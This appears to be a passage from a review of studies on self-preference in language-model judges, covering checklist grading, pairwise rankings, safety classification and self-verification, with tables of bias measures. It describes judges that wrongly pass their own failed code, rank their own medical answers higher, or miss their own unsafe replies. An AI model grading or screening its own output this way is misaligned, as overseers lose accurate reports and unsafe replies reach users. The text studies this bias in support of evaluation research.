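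The content of checklist items may matter more than their number. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models mark answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then removed parts of the marking scheme. Reliability, the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges, was 0.880 with the full scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7.4% of the maximum. A judge can look for the answer given in an item such as "Tells the user to call emergency services now", but has to supply its own standard for "Is the message clear?"

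### Twelve judges and their own failures

Most of these studies did not test whether a judge marks its own output more generously. Lin's did, but with only two model families. Pombal and colleagues made it their main question and had twelve models from five families each serve as author and judge. All twelve models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The study used three benchmarks, IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions that a program can check. The study also used 177 of LiveCodeBench's programming problems, with 5,685 hidden tests. Each test became a checklist item, and the judge had to decide whether the program would pass it.

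Their measure looks only at items that an output really fails. It divides how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models:

Overestimation ratio = (share of its own failed items that the judge passes) ÷ (average share for models outside its family)

If a judge passes 30 of its own 100 failures and 20 of 100 failures by unrelated models, the ratio is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5. A judge that passes 30 of 100 in both cases has a ratio of 1, because it is equally lenient towards its own failures and those of unrelated models. The paper calls this ratio the HSPP ratio, for "harmful self-preference propensity".

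In the table below, an asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1. The code column gives the two rates behind the ratio, with the judge's own failures first. The last column shows how many points, out of 100, each judge added to its own HealthBench score beyond its general tendency to overscore.

| Judge | IFEval ratio | Code: failures wrongly passed, own / unrelated | Code ratio | HealthBench ratio | HealthBench bonus |
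|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 13.9% / 9.0% | 1.54* | 1.16* | +10.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 59.7% / 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03* | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08* | 52.3% / 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.10* | −1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 79.2% / 67.8% | 1.17* | 0.80* | +2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 77.8% / 57.9% | 1.34* | 0.71* | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 28.8% / 13.0% | 2.21* | 0.96* | +0.9 |
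| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 30.4% / 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.06* | −0.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30* | 6.3% / 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.12* | +0.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 19.9% / 3.3% | 5.97* | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 38.0% / 1.9% | 20.15* | 1.54* | +4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 38.0% / 22.3% | 1.71* | 0.90* | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 29.7% / 16.6% | 1.78* | 0.93 | +1.5 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only two are clearly so. Some of the others are based on very few failures. GPT-5, for example, failed 32 instructions and wrongly passed 7 of them, which gives an interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of its own 143 failures, but it also passed almost 96% of the other models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. A ratio near 1 may therefore mean either that a judge is fair or that it approves nearly everything.

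### The ratio of 20

The results are clearest for code, where eight of the twelve judges have ratios reliably above 1. GPT-5's ratio is about 20, because it passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38%) but only 1.9% of other models' failures. This is more serious than the ratio alone shows, since a judge that passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' would have the same ratio but would hardly ever be wrong. GPT-5 is otherwise an excellent judge of code, and its verdicts were right 97% of the time, the best result of the twelve.

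The ratio is a poor guide to how far the scores are off, though. If GPT-5 had judged its own failures as it judged other models', it would have wrongly marked about 120 fewer tests as passes, or 2% of the total. For Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of only 1.34, the figure is about 415 tests, or 7%. Maverick failed far more tests than GPT-5 and wrongly marked most of those failures as passes.

The confidence interval around GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues treated every test as independent when they calculated it, but each problem has about 32 tests. A judge that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one will tend to pass it on many tests, so the 128 wrong verdicts may come from fairly few programs.

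GPT-5 also makes fewer mistakes than most models, and its mistakes may be subtler. To check whether difficulty fully explained the ratio, the team grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. If it did, the ratio should fall to about 1 within each group. For GPT-5, the ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest of the four groups they compared, 7.4 in the next and 0 in the easiest, where GPT-5 caught all its own failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was above 1 in all four groups, though not reliably in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's was reliably above 1 only in the two easier groups, and Qwen 3 235B's was not reliably above 1 in any.

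A stricter check compares GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time and counts only the tests that both models' programs failed. GPT-5's ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. These are better estimates than 20, but they still don't establish that GPT-5 favours its own programs because it wrote them. As a judge, it may repeat the misreading that led to the faulty program.

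### Medical answers

HealthBench has no program to supply gold labels for these answers, and physicians have not marked them, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models, one from each family. They report that each of the five scores above 0.6 against the verdicts physicians have given. These scores are respectable compared with GPT-4.1's 0.709, but they mean that the majority vote is itself often wrong.

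By that standard, six judges had ratios reliably above 1 and four had ratios reliably below 1. Both Llama judges marked their own failures more strictly than other models' failures, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. Both had been more lenient with themselves on code, so a judge's self-preference on one task seems to be a poor guide to its self-preference on another.

The last column of the table matters most for ranking models. For each pair of judge and author, the team subtracted the panel's score from the judge's, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all authors to remove general leniency. By this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The other ten judges range from −2.1 to +2.6 and average 0.1, so GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B account for nearly all of what the paper describes as a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves.

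The two large bonuses should be discounted somewhat. Six other judges, including all of the Llama judges, overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points, so part of its bonus may come from something in its answers that misleads many judges. Both Claude judges also rated GPT-5 higher than the panel did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. Perhaps the panel underrates GPT-5 slightly, and the high score GPT-5 gives its own output is partly justified.

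Other features of the panel lower the estimates. The panel includes each judge or a model from its family, so the standard already contains some of the favouritism it is used to measure. When the team rebuilt the panel without the judge's own family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Comparing GPT-5 only with the other top-scoring models brought its ratio back down to 1.38. GPT-5's ratio stays above 1 in all of these versions, which makes it the most convincing case on HealthBench. GPT-5 wrongly passes 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models' failures, lower rates than on code.

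A steady bonus of four or five points persists over thousands of conversations. Two physicians who mark the same case differ by much more, but their differences on single cases tend to cancel out over that many conversations. To guard against a steady bonus, *JHealthBench-L* reports a model's rank under a second judge whenever the main judge comes from the same developer as the model.

### Which items are most affected

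To find where judges are most lenient toward their own answers, Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 211,872 verdicts from 400 HealthBench conversations. For each property of a checklist item, the model estimates how much more that property raises the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict when a judge grades its own answer than when it grades another model's.

The subject of the conversation made the most difference. The extra odds were 6.5 times higher for conversations about communication, 2.2 times for emergency referrals, 2.1 times for global health and 1.5 times for those that call for complex responses. The figure for communication is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. Items that deduct points were also more affected, a result stressed in the abstract, but only by a factor of 1.08. Item length made no clear difference.

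The heartburn checklist has both kinds of item. The first item concerns an emergency referral and the third deducts points, and the reply scores −29% or 100% depending on how those two are marked. Physicians often disagree about emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas found splits on 25.8% of those cases, the second-highest rate of seven groups. Still, judges do not seem to favour themselves on every subject where the right answer is open to argument. Physicians disagreed most about cases where the model should ask for more context, and Pombal and colleagues found no clear extra self-preference there.

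### Checklists, single scores and pairwise comparison

Pombal and colleagues also ran the IFEval test in other formats with the same criteria. Depending on the format, the judge marked one item at a time, marked all items together, stated the fraction of items that a response met, or picked the better of two responses. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other formats. Checklists did not reduce self-preference compared with asking for the fraction directly. Marking one item at a time gave slightly more self-preference than marking all items together.

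The team suggests that seeing two responses side by side may help a judge to recognise its own. The two formats also allow different mistakes. With a checklist, at least 88% of each judge's errors in its own favour turned a loss into a tie, because the judge passed both responses on every item. IFEval has only one or two items per request, so ties are likely. Longer checklists would give a judge more chances to wrongly score its own response as the winner.

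This comparison covers one benchmark and nine judges, without GPT-5 or the Claude models. In their medical study, Ansari and colleagues found that the bias persisted in seven of eight judges after they removed the grading criteria. They conclude that checklist design is not an effective way to control self-preference. But their judges ranked answers against one another both with and without criteria. The result shows that criteria don't cause the bias, but they did not test whether marking each answer separately would reduce it.

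Lin found no such bias. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 exam questions and marked their own and each other's answers. The Luna judges gave Luna's and Sonnet's answers 0.874 and 0.886 of full marks, respectively, and the Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. After allowing for the Luna judges' slightly higher marks overall, neither family gained from marking its own answers.

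These models are newer than Pombal and colleagues', but the difference may lie in the task. A model marking an exam with the official answer only has to compare two short texts. A model judging code has an equally objective item to check, but it must work out what the program would do, and it can repeat a mistake it made when writing the program. Lin's averages would also hide a modest effect, because the answers earned close to 90% of the marks and left a judge few failures to overlook, whereas the overestimation ratio counts only failures.

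### When the model also writes the checklist

In all of these tests, the standard for a good answer came from physicians, test suites or examination boards. Often a model now sets the standard as well as judging against it. The example command in Zhou and Tan's paper uses GPT-5 mini both to write the checklist and to judge. In Cook and colleagues' variant of TICK, a model uses its own checklists to improve its own responses.

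Suppose the model that wrote the heartburn reply also wrote the checklist, and that it doesn't treat an hour of chest tightness as an emergency. Its checklist might require a likely cause, something to do now, and advice on when to seek help. The heartburn reply meets all three requirements, and so does the reply that tells the user to call an ambulance, so even a careful judge would give both full marks. The overestimation ratio would not reveal the problem, because it counts wrong verdicts on the items and every verdict here is right.

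Some evidence suggests that model-written checklists have gaps of this kind. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses in which human-written checklists improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average over model-written ones. The models' items tended to focus on format and length and to miss unstated requirements, including safety limits. *RubricRAG* (2026) found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.55 between the scores that responses received under the two kinds of checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues are more positive, since more than half of the items they compared appeared in both the human and the generated checklists for the same requests. Their requests mostly stated the requirements explicitly, though, which makes the items easier to guess.

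The survey also reports that one model's checklists are consistent with each other but differ markedly from another model's. If so, a model that grades itself by its own checklist applies its own standards twice, first in writing the items and then in judging the answer against them. That could add to self-preference, but none of these studies measured it. A proper test would vary only who wrote the checklist, with the same answers and judge. Lin's experiment comes nearest, because GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted the marking schemes and the related model Luna gained nothing from them. But Sol took them from published exam papers, most of which came with an official answer.

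## What happens when a model compares its own output with another model's?

A judge that compares two answers without a checklist uses its own criteria for quality. If it also wrote one of the answers, those criteria probably shaped that answer too. This may partly explain why Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in pairwise comparison than with checklists.

### From verdicts to a ranking

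A typical prompt for comparing two answers, written by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, tells the judge to be impartial and to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives a letter that stands for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

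Warning a model about position bias doesn't prevent it. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) used a prompt with such a warning and had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. A researcher who tested only one order could have concluded that ChatGPT strongly favoured itself or strongly favoured its rival, depending on the order. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, its verdict changed with the order in 46.3% of cases, but this fell to 5% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model.

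Researchers who run each pair in both orders have to decide what to do when the judge's preference changes with the order. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, for example, Zheng and colleagues count the result as a tie. Wang and colleagues had the judge score both answers in each order and averaged the scores. Another method, which needs only one run per pair, is to pick the order at random for each question, so that the effect of position balances out over a large number of questions.

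The win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, showing each pair in both orders. Its own answer wins in both orders on 30 questions and loses in both on 20, and the verdict changes with the order on the other 50. The win rate is 55% if those 50 are treated as ties worth half a win each, but 60% if they are left out. The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time also depends on leaving out ties. On the first questions in Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time without ties, but 66% when ties and reversals were included. The experts' agreement with each other also fell, from 81% to 63%.

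Newer judges still often reverse their verdicts when the order of two close answers is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between summaries of the same news article, all cut to about the same length. The judges chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Allowing the answer "equal" and adding a reflection step reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. However, a consistent judge can still be biased towards its own output, since a judge that always chose its own answer would never reverse a verdict.

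Researchers can rank several models by averaging each model's win rates against the others. Many leaderboards instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength score. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. Both methods carry the judge's favouritism into the ranking.

### How a few points change the order

Suppose models A, B and C compete on several thousand questions. With a fair judge, B beats A in 52% of comparisons, and A and B each beat C in 60%. Now suppose A is the judge, and it adds three percentage points to its own win rate against B and against C but judges B against C fairly.

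| Model | Average win rate, fair judge | Average win rate, A as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54.0% | 57.0% |
| B | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 38.5% |

A moves from second place to first. The gap between A and B changes by more than three points because every comparison A gains against B is one B loses. With n models and a bonus of f points, A's average rises by f and each rival's falls by f/(n − 1), so the gap changes by f × n/(n − 1). Here the change is 3 × 3/2 = 4.5 points, and a bonus of 1.4 points would have been enough to put A ahead. Asking more questions reduces chance error but not this bias.

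Judges are also least reliable in close contests to begin with. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 70% of the time when the models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when their win rates were far apart.

### The first reports of "self-enhancement"

Zheng and colleagues took the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe judges that favour their own answers. They had six models answer 80 two-part questions, then compared the win rates the models received from language-model judges with those they received from human experts. Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher than the experts did, and GPT-4 gave itself one 10% higher.

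They didn't treat either figure as proof, because both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled test, since rewriting an answer in another model's style is likely to change its quality. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, reanalysed the same judgements and found that GPT-4 seemed to prefer its own responses. This finding isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same data.

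*Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025) found a larger gap in a study of model-written messages that guide students through their learning. GPT-4-Turbo preferred its own messages to GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 76.7% of comparisons and to Gemini-Pro's in 76.2%. When the other two models judged, GPT-4-Turbo's win rates were 24.7 points lower on average. Those models' own self-preference was only about 2 points. They rated GPT-4-Turbo's messages barely better than the rest, but they were weaker models and may have missed real differences in quality.

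### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

Ansari and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst. The ranking did not have to follow the scores. This produced 4,960 rankings, from which the team calculated three measures:

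- Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge
- Answer Score Bias = score from the answer's own judge − average score from the seven outside judges
- Own-Answer Win Rate = share of rival answers that the judge ranks below its own

If the outside judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the Answer Rank Bias is +3. The average over all judges and questions was +1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges had a positive bias, ranging from +0.32 to +2.94.

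The second and third columns of this table follow from the averages that the paper reports.

| Judge | Average rank from outside judges | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.67 | 1.73 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.65 | 1.43 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
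| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.61 | 5.88 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.03 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.47 | 3.82 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.03 | 6.71 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Each answer has seven rivals, so moving up one rank means winning one more of seven comparisons, which raises the win rate by 14.3 percentage points. On average, the judges' rankings gave their own answers a win rate about 17 points higher than outside judges' rankings did. The difference was 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers had an implied win rate of about 48% in the outside judges' rankings.

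This changed the overall ranking, even with eight judges. With all votes counted, Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. If each model's votes on its own output are left out, Sonnet moves ahead, at 4.47 to Sol's 4.67. If Sol were the only judge, the effect on its own position would be eight times as large.

### Why the measures disagree

Like any comparison along the row, the Own-Answer Win Rate mixes quality with favouritism. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first overall, and their rankings imply a win rate of about 86%.

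Answer Rank Bias, a comparison down the column, avoids this. Ansari and colleagues note that Opus has only the fourth-largest figure, although its answers were the best. But no answer can rank above first place, and outside judges already placed Opus at 2.01 on average. Its Answer Rank Bias therefore could not have exceeded 1.01, and it reached 0.97. The maximum for Sol was 3.67. The measure can't show whether Opus prefers its own answers mildly or as strongly as Sol does.

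GPT-5.6 Terra had the oddest results. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Terra probably gives low scores to all answers, and the lowest to those from other models. Answer Score Bias doesn't correct for this, so Terra appears to be biased against its own answers.

Differences in strictness between judges cancel out in the average over all eight, since each one serves as an outside judge for the other seven. That average is about +0.17 points on the five-point scale, while the average scores of the five models between Opus and the two Qwen models were only 0.25 points apart.

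Counting wins can also hide self-preference, as the Qwen judges show. Their answers were the weakest of the eight, and both judges mostly ranked them below their rivals' answers, so their win rates were only 30.2% and 18.8%. Yet both placed their own answers higher than the outside judges did. Qwen 3.5 122B also gave its own answers 0.64 extra points, which still left them near the bottom.

Answer Rank Bias is the best of these measures, but it slightly overstates the average bias. A judge that moves its own answer up must move others down, so the ranks from other judges, which serve as the standard, already reflect those judges' bias toward their own answers. With eight judges, this effect accounts for one eighth of the measured bias. The judges therefore moved their own answers up by about 1.07 positions on average, and the remaining 0.15 comes from other judges moving those answers down.

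### Without criteria, with names and in conversation

When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria for 100 of the questions, the average bias barely changed, at +1.26 positions. Only one judge, Qwen 3.8 27B, no longer showed a clear bias, at +0.16. The rankings with and without criteria agreed on 91.5% of pairs, but the order of all eight answers was the same only 16.1% of the time.

When the team told the judges which model wrote each answer, for 200 questions, the average bias fell only from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Only Opus's change remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eight judges. Hiding the names in a benchmark therefore does very little to prevent self-preference, since nearly all of it is present when the judges don't see them.

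The subject made little difference either. The average bias ranged from +0.91 positions in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, and chance could explain this variation.

In a second experiment, the models played the doctor in 200 consultations based on published teaching cases. Mistral Small 3.1, which was not among the judges, played the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four per side, and the judges ranked its eight versions after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was +0.57, +0.53, +0.62 and +0.61 positions, with no clear trend. This was about half the bias for single answers, but it was still positive for every model at every length.

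The consultations also show that a win rate can be misleading. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best overall rank after two turns and the worst after eight. Its Own-Answer Win Rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its Answer Rank Bias was still +0.41 after eight turns. Opus's win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4% over the same turns, even though at every length it scored its own consultations more harshly than the outside judges did.

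### Favouritism or consistent standards?

Ansari and colleagues published before the blinded physician review was finished, so they could check each model's judgements only against those of other models. When Sol ranks its own answers three places higher than the other models do, either Sol or the others may be wrong. The team also collected only one answer from each model per question and ran each judgement once, so we don't know how much the results would vary on a second run.

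Even when measured accurately, a large Answer Rank Bias may only mean that a judge has different values from the others. Suppose one model believes an answer about chest pain should start by telling the reader to call an ambulance, while the other seven prefer to explain the possible causes first. That model will write its answer this way and rank it first, and the others will rank it lower. Its Answer Rank Bias will be large even if it would have ranked the same answer first whoever wrote it.

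The results with names fit this explanation because they suggest that judges respond to something in the text, not to the author's identity. They fit a preference for the judge's own style equally well. Length could also contribute, since answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and judges may differ in how much they value the extra detail. But self-preference was weaker than usual for the longer clinical answers and stronger for the longer consultations, so length doesn't explain both results.

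A direct test would check how each judge ranks other models' answers that share the relevant features with its own. The stand-in control that Roytburg and colleagues use partly does this, but nobody has applied it to these rankings. Until someone does, the +1.22 positions are good evidence that the choice of judge affects the result, and weaker evidence of favouritism. The effect of the judge is already a serious problem for a developer comparing products, because answers like Sol's will score higher on a benchmark judged by Sol, whatever the reason.

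### Human labels and control judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a trained annotator chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve model judges compared the same pairs in both orders. On average, they gave the same verdict in both orders in only 64.8% of cases, with a range from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

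The team measured self-preference for twelve combinations of a judge and an author model. In two of these the judge and author are the same model, and in the rest they belong to the same family. The measure is:

Excess = (J − H) − (C − H)

J is how often the judge prefers the author's responses, H is how often the human annotators do, and C is the average for six control judges from other model families. If J is 60%, H is 50% and C is 54%, the judge is 10 points above the annotators and the control judges are 4 points above them, so the excess is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

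Nine of the twelve combinations had an excess between +5.2 and +11.0 points. The average excess across all twelve was largest for overall quality (+5.7) and naturalness (+5.3), which leave the most room for taste, and smallest for safety (+1.7). This table shows eight of the combinations. The last column compares the average length of the author's responses with that of the other four authors' responses.

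| Judge | Author model | Excess (points) | Length of the author's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 | Longest |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | Shortest |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 | Middling |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 | Longest |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 | Longest |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | Shortest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | Among the shortest |
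| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | Second shortest |

The human labels contribute less than they seem to, because H appears twice in the formula with opposite signs. If all the judges are measured on the same comparisons, H cancels out and leaves J − C. In the example, 60 − 54 also gives 6. The labels only correct for differences in coverage, as some judges often failed to return a usable verdict. In effect, this is another comparison with outside judges. Two of the six control judges were among the weakest in the study, so a good judge could differ from them simply by being right more often. The labels come from one annotator per pair, so the team could not measure how much annotators agree.

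Length may explain both cases in which a model judged its own responses. Relative to the human annotators, GPT-4o-mini had the strongest preference for long responses of all twelve judges. It favoured its own responses, which were the longest in all six languages where it was an author, and marked down GPT-4's, which were the shortest in English. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-strongest preference for long responses. It slightly disfavoured its own medium-length responses and favoured the long ones from Llama 3 70B. Length is also consistent with GPT-5 favouring GPT-4's responses much more than the annotators did, because in English GPT-5 chose the longer response less often than they did.

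Claude Sonnet 4 generally preferred longer responses, yet it favoured the short responses of two older Claude models, so length does not easily explain its choice. This is the most convincing sign of favouritism in the benchmark, but the favoured responses came from related models, not from the judge itself.

Zarei and colleagues' comparison of summaries comes closer to holding length constant. The longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons before they enforced a length limit, and about 57% afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to serve as both author and judge, and overall it did not favour its own summaries more than the other three judges did. But two of those three also came from OpenAI, and if they shared its preferences, the comparison would understate any self-preference.

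## What happens when a model classifies its own output as correct, safe or acceptable?

A judge that classifies an output sees no rival answer, so favouritism shows up as mistakes that it lets through.

### Labels, thresholds and two kinds of error

A developer who wants to screen medical replies might give the judge two labels, "unsafe" for replies that might lead a user who follows them to delay urgent care or come to harm, and "safe" for everything else. The judge receives the user's question, the reply and both definitions, and returns one label. It should label the heartburn reply "unsafe". The wording of the definitions matters because a judge that checks only for "harmful instructions" might pass this reply, which does mention an ambulance.

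If the judge gives a risk score instead, a lower threshold for blocking replies catches more unsafe ones but also stops more safe ones.

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that it labels safe. Overall accuracy is a poor guide. If one output in ten is unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe is right 90% of the time, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%.

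Suppose two models each write 1,000 replies, including 100 unsafe ones, and one of the models judges both sets. It flags 90% of the other model's unsafe replies but only 75% of its own.

| Author model | Unsafe replies the judge catches | Reported unsafe rate, no false alarms | Reported unsafe rate, 2% of safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other model | 90 of 100 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| The judge itself | 75 of 100 | 7.5% | 9.3% |

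If two models each give unsafe replies 10% of the time, and the judge misses a quarter of its own model's unsafe replies but only a tenth of the other's, it reports unsafe rates of 7.5% and 9% when it has no false alarms. Its own model looks one sixth safer, although 25 unsafe replies in every 1,000 from that model reach users, compared with 10 from the other. If the judge also flags 2% of safe replies, both reported rates are within a point of the true 10%, and the totals don't show how many unsafe replies it missed. A researcher who knows the judge's miss rate and false alarm rate can correct the reported figure, but needs separate error rates for each model that wrote the replies.

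Outside judges also make errors, including false alarms that the author model might not raise. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), other models acting as reviewers raised 1,995 false alarms, and a keyword search attributed 187 of them (9.4%) to the reviewer's own training. In most of these 187, the reviewer said that a feature or tool specific to the author model did not exist. The team did not validate the keyword search, so 9.4% is a rough estimate.

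### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an influential early study at Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They recorded the probability the model gave to "True", which they called P(True). A threshold of 0.5 turns this probability into a classification.

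The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems and short programs, and the largest model had 52 billion parameters. Answers to which this model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This difference grew with model size, which suggested that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The probabilities were less trustworthy. A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% turn out to be right. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

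Kadavath and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible. Judges of every size also classified smaller models' answers more easily. Neither finding establishes favouritism, because a small model's mistakes may be obvious to any reader. A model's own mistakes may also be the hardest for it to judge, since it is unlikely to write an answer that it could easily recognise as wrong. To separate these explanations, several judges would need to classify the same mistakes.

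### Wrong answers in a fresh context

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that read both images and text. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each then judged its own answers in a fresh context, without being told who had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

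A judge that is lenient towards every model would produce the same result without favouring itself, so the team also had all six judges classify the wrong answers of all six models, which gave 122,364 verdicts. A statistical model then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, much as Awuni and colleagues separate generosity, strength and favouritism in pairwise comparison. After this adjustment, all six judges still favoured their own mistakes, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A judge that accepts half of comparable mistakes by other models would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

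The same judges were also more willing to accept their own correct answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, authorship raised acceptance by an average of 17.6 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.5 points for right ones. Self-judging therefore made the judges somewhat worse at catching errors but less likely to reject good answers. Jin and colleagues stress the 7.1-point difference because it suggests that leniency is greatest for wrong answers, where it does most harm. However, much of that difference comes from Gemma 4 E4B. Without it, the average difference would be about 3 points, and for Phi-4-Multimodal the increase was larger for right answers.

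Repeated mistakes could explain much of the effect, as they can in Roytburg and colleagues' comparisons. When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues leave the cause open. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) offers similar evidence, since its judges were more likely to accept wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own.

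A model may miss errors in its own output because they are hard to spot, rather than because it favours its own work. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve olympiad problems, and paid mathematicians to label each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The three models then classified the same steps. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so these were probably harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.

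Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. This suggests a little more strongly that it favors its own output, but correct steps can also differ in how easy they are to follow.

Many of the 29 judges in the study were so lenient that it made little difference who wrote the steps they judged. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of incorrect ones.

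### Two results with no sign of favouritism

According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Guey and Bougault found no self-preference in four families of mid-range models when they used a program to decide which outputs were valid. Their data could not rule out effects smaller than 13 points. That limit is only slightly below the 15-point gap in the worked example above, so a bias large enough to matter in practice could still exist.

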